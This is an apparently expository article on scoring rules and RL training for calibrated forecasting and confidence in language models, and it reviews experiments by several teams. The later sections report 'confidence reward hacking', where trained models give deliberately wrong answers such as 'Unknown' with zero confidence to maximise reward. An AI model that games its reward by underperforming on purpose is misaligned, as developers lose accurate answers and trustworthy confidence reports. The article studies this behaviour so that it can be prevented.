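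For some questions, people want to know what would happen if no one read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where users hope that the warning will prevent what it describes. A bank regulator might likewise want to know the chance of a run if no forecast is published, but a depositor who has just read the forecast needs to know the chance of a run now that it has been published.

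The scheme also constrains how people use the oracle. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides 1% of them, 100 questions yield one training example on average. The automatic grader must be able to measure the result without being open to manipulation, and people must still do whatever the question presupposes. An oracle that predicts whether a treatment will work learns nothing from a hidden answer unless someone then tries the treatment. People must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then have an incentive to predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer might be self-fulfilling.

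Training on past questions, as Turtel and colleagues do, has much the same structure, because nobody could act on the model's forecast before the event. The score rewards honest probabilities of what happens when the forecast has no influence. If people later act on the deployed model's forecasts, those forecasts can be wrong in the same way as the oracle's.

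## Experiments in which the outcome comes from outside the model

Conditions are best for scoring rules when the events are real, a fixed resolver determines the answers, and the model gives one probability per question. Every strictly proper rule then rewards honest forecasts most. Experiments can show how close a model gets to honest forecasting after limited training, and whether the training method distorts the incentive.

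### Five rules on the same questions

Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scoring rules on questions built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times from the same starting point and changed only the reward. Each run had 200 steps with a batch size of 32, less than one pass through the training questions.

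For the test, they sampled five forecasts per question from each model:

| Reward in training | Brier penalty | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
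| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The Brier penalty is the halved version, (q − y)², and lower is better. Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over ten bins of similar forecasts. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Of the test questions, 28.5% resolved to yes. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier penalty of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598.

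Training improved the forecasts under every rule, and the choice of rule mattered less than whether the model was trained. Four of the five models have Brier penalties within 0.0032 of one another, and those four improved on the untrained model by 0.018 to 0.021. The models trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on, but their Brier penalties differ by only 0.0005. The significance tests on the Brier penalty compare each trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show that one rule beats another.

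The main comparison also used only one run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. They used the same training settings for all five rules, and a rule that did poorly might have done better with settings tuned to it. The models also came to write replies of very different lengths, from an average of about 360 tokens under the spherical rule to about 2,700 under Beta(8,8), so they used different amounts of computation.

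Beta(8,8) is the only rule that clearly did worse than the others, and the model's calibration error barely fell under it. The likely reason is the rule's shape. Under any smooth proper rule, a small misreport lowers the expected score by about half the curvature of G at the true probability times the squared error. For the halved Brier score, that curvature is the same everywhere. For Beta(8,8), it is proportional to q⁷(1 − q)⁷, so the same small error lowers the expected score about 1,300 times less at a true probability of 0.1 than at 0.5. Because the rule is strictly proper, 0.1 is still the single best report there, but a model loses almost nothing by reporting 0.15. Most of these questions resolved to no, so many of the forecasts that needed correcting were probably in this nearly flat region.

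A rule may also affect the kind of errors a model makes. Turtel and colleagues split each model's improvement into three estimated parts: less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information (variation that tracks the outcomes) and less noise (variation that does not). The Brier reward increased information the most, and the logarithmic reward reduced noise the most. This difference also appeared when the experiment was repeated with three seeds. If it holds for other models, a developer who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging removes noise but can't add information.

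The grading needed two safeguards. The first was the clipping that caps the logarithmic penalty, so the logarithmic results are for a rule that penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the textbook version does. The second was a fixed score for replies without a readable probability: 0 under the spherical rule, −1 under the Brier and beta rules, and −8 under the logarithmic rule. Each of these is no better than the score of the worst valid forecast under the same rule. If unreadable replies had scored 0 under the Brier rule, the model would have done best by never giving a forecast. At most 0.27% of replies in the tests were unreadable.

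### Letting the model choose its evidence

Ye and colleagues gave their model more control, letting it choose what to search for and which articles to read before each forecast. It could see only articles dated no later than the forecast.

This kind of control doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest. Whatever the model has read, its best report is the probability that this evidence supports, and because G is convex, better evidence raises the expected score. Suppose a forecaster's current probability is 0.7, and reading an article would move it to either 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chances. Its expected halved Brier score is −0.21 without the article and −0.17 with it. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that the shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of an information gap, due to evidence the model did not find, and a reporting gap, due to misjudging the evidence it found.

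After training on the full Brier score instead of the halved one, GLM-4.5-Air's penalty on 230 later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its top choice was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. To test whether the model had become better at finding articles or at using them, the researchers saved the articles it found before and after training and asked both versions to forecast from each set. With the same articles, the trained version's penalty was about 0.06 lower than the untrained version's. Switching from the old articles to the new ones lowered either version's penalty by about 0.015. Most of the measured gain therefore came from better use of the evidence, though the trained version was also 0.035 better with no articles, which suggests that part of the gain came from better default guesses.

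They also scored forecasts made on several dates for the same event against that event's outcome. Their objective sums these scores without dividing by the time the question stayed open, so it avoids the outcome-dependent weights that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open. Training on several dates gave a penalty of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for training on one date per event.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

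Both teams made an important change to GRPO. The standard method subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the reply's advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that reply.

Turtel and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. Liu and colleagues proposed this variant in 2025, objecting that the division weights questions differently according to their difficulty. In forecasting, the division also changes which probability is best to report.

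Subtracting the group's average score is harmless because it shrinks the average update slightly without changing its direction. The update shrinks because the average includes the reply's own score. The model samples the other replies independently, so their scores do not systematically favour any particular report and their effect averages out. Ye and colleagues prove that the average update is exactly 1 − 1/G times what it would be without the subtraction, where G is the number of replies in the group. For a group of eight, the factor is seven eighths. The proof requires each reply's score to depend only on its own report and the shared outcome, so rewards that compare replies with one another need a separate analysis.

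Dividing by the standard deviation is not harmless, as a group of two replies shows. Take the earlier pair of replies, 0.6 and 0.8, under the halved Brier score:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| Score for 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 |
| Advantage of 0.8 after subtraction | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| Advantage of 0.8 after division | +1 | −1 |

If the true chance is 0.55, 0.6 is a better forecast than 0.8. After subtraction alone, the 0.8 reply has an average advantage of 0.55 × 0.06 − 0.45 × 0.14 = −0.03, so training favours 0.6. After division, its average advantage is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10, so training favours 0.8. The Brier score penalizes the 0.8 reply more when the event does not happen than it rewards that reply when the event does. Division removes this difference, so the advantage depends only on which reply was closer to the outcome. For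 any event with a chance above one half, the higher number is usually closer.

In larger groups, dividing the scores by their spread has the same effect as weighting each outcome by one over the spread of the scores when it occurs. The tangent formula gives the size of the distortion. Under any smooth proper rule for yes-or-no questions, a small increase in the report q changes the score at a rate of (1 − q)G″(q) if the event happens and −qG″(q) if it doesn't. When the replies cluster closely around q, the spreads of the scores in these two cases are therefore in the ratio 1 − q to q. Dividing by them multiplies the odds of the event, p/(1 − p), by q/(1 − q).

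Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the replies cluster there. The best report under the distorted reward is then about 0.84. Once the replies cluster around 0.84, the best report rises to about 0.93, and it keeps moving towards 1. If the true chance is below one half, the best report moves towards 0 in the same way. If it is exactly one half, the best report stays there.

The calculation depends on the scoring rule only through G″(q), which cancels, so switching between the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules can't solve the problem. Dividing by the spread breaks the incentive and also removes most of the differences between proper rules.

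### Overconfidence in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained forecasters on the logarithmic score with and without the division. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen chance of "yes". The model was a simple table that took only the category as input and returned one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99.

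After training with standard GRPO, the model predicted 0.01 for every category with a true chance below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, about what this behaviour implies, because chances spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, the error was 0.002.

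The second experiment used laboratory data and a real language model, Qwen3-4B. The data came from a study in which biologists reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells and measured the effects on other genes. The model received the name of a gene and a pattern of activity described by 15 other genes, and had to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing the named gene would strongly affect that pattern. The test covered genes whose suppression the model had not seen in training.

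| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | AUC, artificial data | AUC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average score of the other replies in the group from each reply's score. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict the score and subtracts that prediction. Neither divides by the group's spread. The third well-calibrated method in the table, which subtracts the average of the whole group, is almost the same as RLOO. Its advantage is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, where G is the number of replies in the group, so their agreement is expected. PPO is the more informative control because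 it estimates its baseline differently.

Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of standard GRPO's error. All of these methods can clip their updates, which limits how far one batch of replies can change the model but in theory also biases the update. In the artificial experiment, they trained models with each method, without clipping and at two clipping strengths. Standard GRPO had an error of 0.239 in all three settings, and the other methods never exceeded 0.008.

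Accuracy did not reveal the problem. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", all four methods were right about 75% of the time on the artificial data and 67% or 68% of the time on the gene data. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed that one model gave near-certain forecasts and was wrong a third of the time. AUC fell because standard GRPO trained the model to report the same probability for a 55% event and a 95% event, so its forecasts no longer ranked them.

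The figure of 0.292 is probably higher than a careful developer would get. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version of the model with the best reward on separate validation data. They took standard GRPO from the same point in training to see where its predictions ended up, even though its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping earlier would have hidden part of the problem but left its cause in place.

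The delay before the reward fell fits Bereket and Leskovec's analysis of the advantages. When a model's replies are spread evenly over all probabilities, the scores vary equally whether or not the event happens, so the division introduces no bias. The bias appears as the replies begin to agree and grows as they become more extreme. In a simulation with a true chance of 0.7, they found this pattern for the logarithmic and Brier scores. They trained models only on the logarithmic score, so their evidence about the Brier score comes from the simulation alone.

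### Questions with more than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues filled that gap and extended the theory to any number of outcomes. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the model's scores across its possible replies when outcome k occurs, and let ε be the small constant that trainers add to avoid dividing by zero. For very large groups, they prove that standard GRPO pushes the model towards

p̃ₖ = [pₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [pⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)]

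instead of the true probabilities pₖ. If every outcome has a positive probability, the two lists agree only when all the σₖ are equal.

Ye and colleagues show that the shift makes the forecast sharper, and so overconfident, if scores have a smaller spread when likelier outcomes occur, but it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reward is the Brier score, and the replies cluster around the truth, differing mainly in how they divide 0.8 between the first two outcomes and hardly at all on the third. The spreads are then roughly in the ratio 4:6:1, and the shifted target is about (0.33, 0.13, 0.53). The least likely outcome gets the largest share because its scores barely vary, and dividing by their small spread gives it a large weight. How far training follows that target depends on how much the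 replies vary in its direction, and the target itself changes as the model does.

The researchers did observe overconfidence in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both the Brier score and a logarithmic score with a floor, and tested every saved version of each model. Under both rewards, the models trained with the division fell further behind those trained without it as training went on. They did worse on both scores, including the one they had not been trained on, while the accuracy of their top choices stayed about the same. In a standard decomposition of the Brier score, most of the loss came from stated probabilities that didn't match observed frequencies. The models could still distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but stated probabilities that were too extreme.

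The Brier runs also show the loss, so the unbounded penalty of the logarithmic rule can't explain it. Unreadable replies can't explain it either, because the comparison covers only questions on which both models gave a valid forecast. The theory is less exact for these runs than for the artificial experiment. Its formula assumes very large groups of replies based on the same evidence, whereas the actual groups had 16 replies, each based on its own searches. Penalties for badly formatted answers also contributed to the spread that the trainer divided by.

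### Rewarding correctness minus the stated probability

A proper reward can train dishonest forecasts with standard GRPO, and an improper reward can train honest ones because of how the trainer computes the update.

Models like Jev and Laya return a probability for every option on a list without writing any text. During training, such a model can sample one option from its own distribution. The option's score is 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. An option given a probability of 0.6 therefore scores 0.4 if correct and −0.6 if wrong.

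Without the subtraction, the average reward would be the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. The subtraction is meant to make confidence costly. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short derivation of its effect and credit the observation to the developer of eve-rlcd, an open-source decision model. Let qₐ be the probability of option a, and let cₐ be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise. The standard update, called REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln qₐ and treats the reward as a fixed number. Averaged over the options that the model might sample, the update is

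Σₐ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½∇Σₐ (qₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses the identity qₐ∇ln qₐ = ∇qₐ. The last expression is half the gradient of the full Brier score, so on average training pushes the model towards the true probabilities.

A forecaster that simply maximized the same reward would not report them. If the true probabilities are pₐ, the average reward is Σₐ qₐ(pₐ − qₐ), which is zero for every honest report. With K options, the maximum is at

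qₐ = ½(pₐ + 1/K),

which is halfway between the truth and a uniform distribution. For two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the best report is (0.6, 0.4), with an average reward of 0.02. In the three-outcome example, it is about (0.42, 0.32, 0.27) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Changing q affects the average reward by changing both how often the model samples each option and how much each option earns. The two results differ because REINFORCE holds the reward fixed and so includes only the first effect. At (0.6, 0.4), the first option earns 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average and the second earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The update therefore raises the first option's probability until it reaches 0.7, even though this lowers the average reward from 0.02 to 0.

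Letting the gradient pass through the subtracted probability will train the model towards the halfway report, and so will a search method that compares whole models by their average reward. Selecting the saved version with the highest average reward is risky for the same reason, since a perfectly honest model averages zero and an underconfident one can score higher. Using a separate proper score avoids this problem.

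In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested the reward on a small decision model, using labels from existing datasets. The model, also called SanSi, passes its input through the same layers up to eight times and returns probabilities after each pass. For the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, they used an ordinary supervised loss, the sum of a logarithmic and a Brier penalty. For the remaining steps, the model sampled 32 answers per item after each pass, and they subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward without dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

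Gan and colleagues compared training on the reward with supervised training, using three seeds for each method and 10,027 test items. Accuracy was almost the same, at 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% with the supervised loss. Calibration error was lower with the reward, at 0.076 against 0.093, and this held for all three seeds. The reward did worse on items from which they had removed the information needed to answer. The correct response to these items was to spread the probability evenly, but the model trained on the reward confidently answered 21.6% of them, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model.

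The experiment shows that the reward can train a reasonably calibrated model after a supervised start. It doesn't show that sampling answers improves calibration, because the supervised loss also contained a logarithmic penalty, while the reward follows only the Brier gradient. Gan and colleagues explain that they left out the division because, with two options, it removes the effect of how far the stated probability was from the outcome, as in the two-reply example. The divided advantages then depend only on which answer earned more and how often the model sampled each.

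When the correct label is known, Antunes and colleagues recommend applying a proper score to the whole list of probabilities, which has the same optimum as the reward but avoids the noise from sampling. The reward is useful when the trainer learns only whether the chosen action was right. Their example is an office that sends a court document to one of its units and then learns only whether that unit was the right one. REINFORCE can still follow the Brier gradient on average, because it needs only the result for the option that the model sampled.

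All of this depends on the stated probability being the one the model samples from. When a language model writes an answer and then a confidence as text, it samples the confidence too, so the update takes into account how the written number affects the reward. If the reward is correctness minus stated confidence, it is then highest for any given answer when the model writes 0%.

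## Experiments in which the model chooses the answer its confidence is about

Suppose a model answers a trivia question and then states the probability, c, that its answer is right. The grader checks the answer against a key but scores only the stated probability, using the halved Brier score −(c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, honestly stating 60% gives an expected score of −0.24. If the model instead answers "Unknown", which is certain to be wrong, and states 0%, it scores 0, the highest possible score.

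The rule is still strictly proper, because for any given answer the model does best by stating the true chance that the answer is right. But the model also chooses the answer, which affects how well an honest forecast can score. Honest forecasts score best when the outcome is nearly certain, and the easiest way for the model to make it so is to give an answer it knows is wrong. The rule can even favour the worse of two serious answers. With honest forecasts, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.21, which is better than the −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance.

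Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It can happen without the model planning it. Training reinforces the answer and the confidence together, so if a few sampled replies happen to pair a useless answer with a confidence near zero, such replies become more common.

### The extra condition

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right and it reports p, its honest expected score is

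G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

The model cannot raise p above what its ability allows, but it can reduce p to any lower value, for example by giving its best answer on some attempts and gibberish on the rest. Giving its best answer every time is therefore optimal, whatever its ability, only if G never falls as p rises.

The slope of G is f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p). The last two terms together are the effect of changing the report while the chance of being right stays fixed, which is zero at the honest report under any smooth proper rule. The slope is therefore f(p) − g(p), and the extra condition is that a right answer must score at least as high as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so f(p) − g(p) is smallest at zero confidence, and checking f(0) ≥ g(0) is enough.

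The halved Brier score fails this check because, at zero confidence, a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for right answers makes both scores 0. The table shows an honest model's expected score under several rewards, all of which give 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
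| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Logarithmic alone | −0.61 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

"Brier" here is the halved Brier score, and "correctness" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Where an entry is negative, the model scores higher by giving up than by trying. Partial sabotage never scores higher than both honest effort and giving up completely, because G is convex and so is highest at one end of the range of the model's possible chances of being right.

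### Adding a Brier score to a correctness reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models on the third reward in the table, y − (c − y)², and calls the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). It proves that, for any given answer, stating the true chance p that the answer is right maximizes the expected reward. It also proves that, when the model reports honestly, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, because that reward is p², which increases as p goes from 0 to 1.

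The proof also covers other rules. It requires that, at any given confidence, the scoring penalty for a right answer exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than λ, the bonus for a right answer. Any bounded proper rule meets this condition for some finite bonus. The logarithmic rule does not, because at confidence c its two penalties differ by ln((1 − c)/c), which is 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%, and grows without limit as c approaches zero. With this rule, giving up therefore scores higher on sufficiently hard questions, whatever the bonus.

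Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone, and a separate model to judge that copy's answers.

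| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model judges | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR removed most of the calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on and roughly halved it on other kinds. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy nearly unchanged (72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without). Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis step, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, whereas adding that step to the correctness-only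 model lowered its error only to 0.34.

RLCR scores one answer at a time, so it does little to keep a model's confidences in incompatible answers from summing to more than one. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, these confidences summed to about one on HotpotQA but to more than one on other datasets.

The conference abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports better calibration with "no loss in accuracy". In a later comparison, *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) did find a loss. They trained several models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% when rewarded for correctness alone. For a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. That 7.4-point loss is too large for a developer to ignore, but it doesn't contradict the theorem,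 which describes the best possible policy and not how quickly training reaches it.

Lee and Lee propose a reward that adds a second stated confidence, r, in the reasoning that led to the answer. It subtracts a multiple of (c − r)² from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, this brought accuracy back to 56.5% and lowered calibration error from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.18. But the extra terms make the reward improper. If both multiples are λ, the best stated confidence works out to p/(1 + λp(1 − p)). For a true chance of 0.7, that is 0.69 when λ is 0.1 and 0.58 when λ is 1. As with focal loss, this may help an overconfident model, but it would make a well-calibrated one worse.

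### What happens when giving up pays

Tan and colleagues extended the theory to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. They call a scheme non-hackable if it is proper and G never falls as the chance of being right rises, and they trained models on rewards that break this condition. They distinguish a weak version of non-hackability from a strict one. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is weakly non-hackable, because trying always earns at least as much as giving up, but the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

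Most of their experiments used Qwen 2.5 (3B), which gave eight replies to each question and stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. They used GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards. The datasets were the mathematics collections BigMath and DeepMath, which is harder, and both the original HotpotQA and a version with paragraphs removed. In the modified version, easy questions kept both relevant paragraphs, medium ones kept one and hard ones kept neither. The table shows percentage accuracy after training.

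| Reward | BigMath easy | BigMath hard | DeepMath easy | DeepMath hard | Modified HotpotQA easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Logarithmic or Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 93.9 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 95.3 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
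| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 95.0 | 31.4 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Correctness + Brier | 95.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

On every dataset, the model stopped giving right answers when Tan and colleagues based the reward only on its stated confidence. A developer who looked only at calibration would have picked these models as the best. Their calibration error on BigMath was 0.005, compared with 0.024 for models rewarded for correctness plus the Brier score. The 0.005 is an artefact of the grader, which converts a stated 0 to 0.5/101 to avoid infinite penalties.

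Adding a correctness bonus that was too small gave less uniform results. Accuracy collapsed on DeepMath and barely changed on BigMath. On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness plus doubled Brier gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones than the model trained on correctness alone. A loss concentrated on harder questions would be hard to notice if a model was improving overall. By the last step of training, some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

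Two thresholds help explain this pattern. Under correctness plus doubled Brier, the expected reward G(p) is p(2p − 1), which falls until p reaches 0.25 and becomes positive only above 0.5. Below 0.25, even a slight drop in the chance of being right raises the expected reward. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small improvement raises it, but giving up altogether raises it more. For correctness plus the logarithmic score, the thresholds are about 0.27 and 0.648, so giving up raises the expected reward on more questions. This reward did more damage than doubled Brier on BigMath and the modified HotpotQA.

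The model gave up on the datasets where its chance of being right was usually below these thresholds. Trained on correctness alone, it answered about 67% of BigMath questions correctly, compared with 39% to 53% in the three difficulty bands of DeepMath. The thresholds don't fully explain the result, because they apply to each question separately, and the model should still have tried the DeepMath questions it was likely to get right. It may have learned to give up on every question before it could tell which ones those were. It also mostly kept trying on the hard BigMath questions, where it was right only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

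Doubled Brier is an ordinary choice because it is the full Brier score. A programmer who adds a correctness bonus of 1 to it gets the reward that collapsed on DeepMath. The same bonus is enough with the halved version.

Scaling down the logarithmic term also works, provided there is a lowest confidence the model can state. If the designer multiplies the term by k, a right answer receives a lower reward than a wrong one only at confidences below 1/(1 + e^(1/k)), which is 0.27 for k = 1. Tan and colleagues set k to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which lowers this threshold to 1/203, just below the lowest confidence their grader could record. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the correctness-only model on all four datasets.

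Meeting the condition didn't guarantee good accuracy. One strictly non-hackable scheme pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Training with it gave only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions and 29% on the hard ones, well below the accuracy from rewarding correctness alone. This may be because the scheme rewards effort only weakly on hard questions. When the chance p of being right is small, the expected reward for honest reporting is about p²/2, half as much as under RLCR.

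Non-hackable schemes also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalises both equally, and Tan and colleagues built families of schemes that penalise one more than the other. On BigMath, training on correctness alone left the model's average confidence 32 percentage points above its accuracy. The gap was 18 points with a scheme very lenient towards overconfidence and 2 points with RLCR's reward. One of the schemes that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence left the model underconfident by 4 points. Most of the other datasets and models showed the same trend.

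### The spherical rule

Tan and colleagues did not train a model on the spherical rule, so what follows is a derivation from the published conditions and not an experimental result. At a stated confidence of c, the spherical score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one is

(2c − 1)/√(c² + (1 − c)²),

which rises from −1 at zero confidence to 1 at full confidence.

Used alone, the spherical rule is hackable. Giving up, which means submitting a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, scores 1, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.762. With a bonus of 1 for correct answers, right and wrong answers score the same at zero confidence, and the scheme becomes strictly non-hackable. Honest answers with a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of being right then have expected scores of 1.06, 1.32 and 1.81, compared with 1 for giving up. If the bonus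 is only 0.5, giving up has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%.

The spherical rule thus needs the same bonus as the halved Brier score, and like Brier it needs no floor on the stated confidence. It is weak on hard questions because, with a bonus of exactly 1, the gain from trying is about p²/2 when p is small, the same as for the scheme that did poorly on DeepMath. A larger bonus would fix this, because each unit above 1 adds p to the gain without changing the best confidence.

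### Fixing the answer before training the confidence

A trainer can also take the choice of answer out of the model's control. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) splits each reply into two steps. The model first answers the question. The trainer then treats that answer as part of the prompt, has the model state a confidence from 0 to 10, and updates the model only on the text of the confidence. The answer is already right or wrong when the reward applies, so the model is in the same position as a forecaster of an outside event. The ordinary guarantee holds again without a correctness bonus, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use a clipped logarithmic rule.

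Training Llama-3-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA lowered its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. AUC, which here measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly better calibration error (0.019) but a worse AUC (0.82). On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, training lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.08.

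The improvement carried over to some new subjects but not to others. The model trained on TriviaQA, with no further training, had a calibration error of 0.11 on medical exam questions, down from 0.45 before it was trained. On common-sense questions its error was 0.29, about the same as before. Results also varied between models. Qwen-2.5-3B still had a calibration error of 0.15 after training on TriviaQA, although its AUC reached 0.91. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

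This method does not improve the answers. Rewarding Doubt leaves the model about as accurate as it was at the start, whereas RLCR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 62.1% while also training the confidence. A developer who uses this method and wants better answers has to train the answers separately. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this that came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires two large models.

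Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding only calibration, as Rewarding Doubt does, could teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues' models learned to do this, but their training also updated the answers. When training updates only the confidence, it does not reward answers whose correctness is easy to predict. Answers can still drift, because the same network produces both the answers and the confidence. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 66.9% to 68.3% for Gemma-2-9B. A developer who picks among saved versions of a model by their average confidence score would also bring the problem back, since a version that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence gets the highest score.

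Another option is to train the confidence with supervision. *ConfTuner* fine-tunes models on a Brier score adapted to the tokens in which they state their confidence, and proves that this loss is proper. The training requires a record of which answers were right, but no target confidences. Tan and colleagues note that ConfTuner, like Rewarding Doubt, treats accuracy as secondary.

### Paying the model to abstain

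Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed letting the model decline to answer. The grader announces a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of (p − t)/(1 − t), so the model maximizes its expected score by answering when p is above t and declining when p is below it.

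Under this reward, the designer sets the threshold t, the chance of being right below which declining has a higher expected reward than answering. If t is above zero, a deliberately wrong answer always scores lower than declining. However, a single threshold gives the model no reason to improve on questions it will decline anyway. If t is 0.75, raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60% leaves the best expected reward at 0.

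This scheme looks very different from RLCR, but the two are closely related. Imagine that the grader runs the quiz at every threshold at once and treats a stated confidence of c as a decision to answer at all thresholds below c and decline at the rest. If each threshold has weight w(t), the total rewards are

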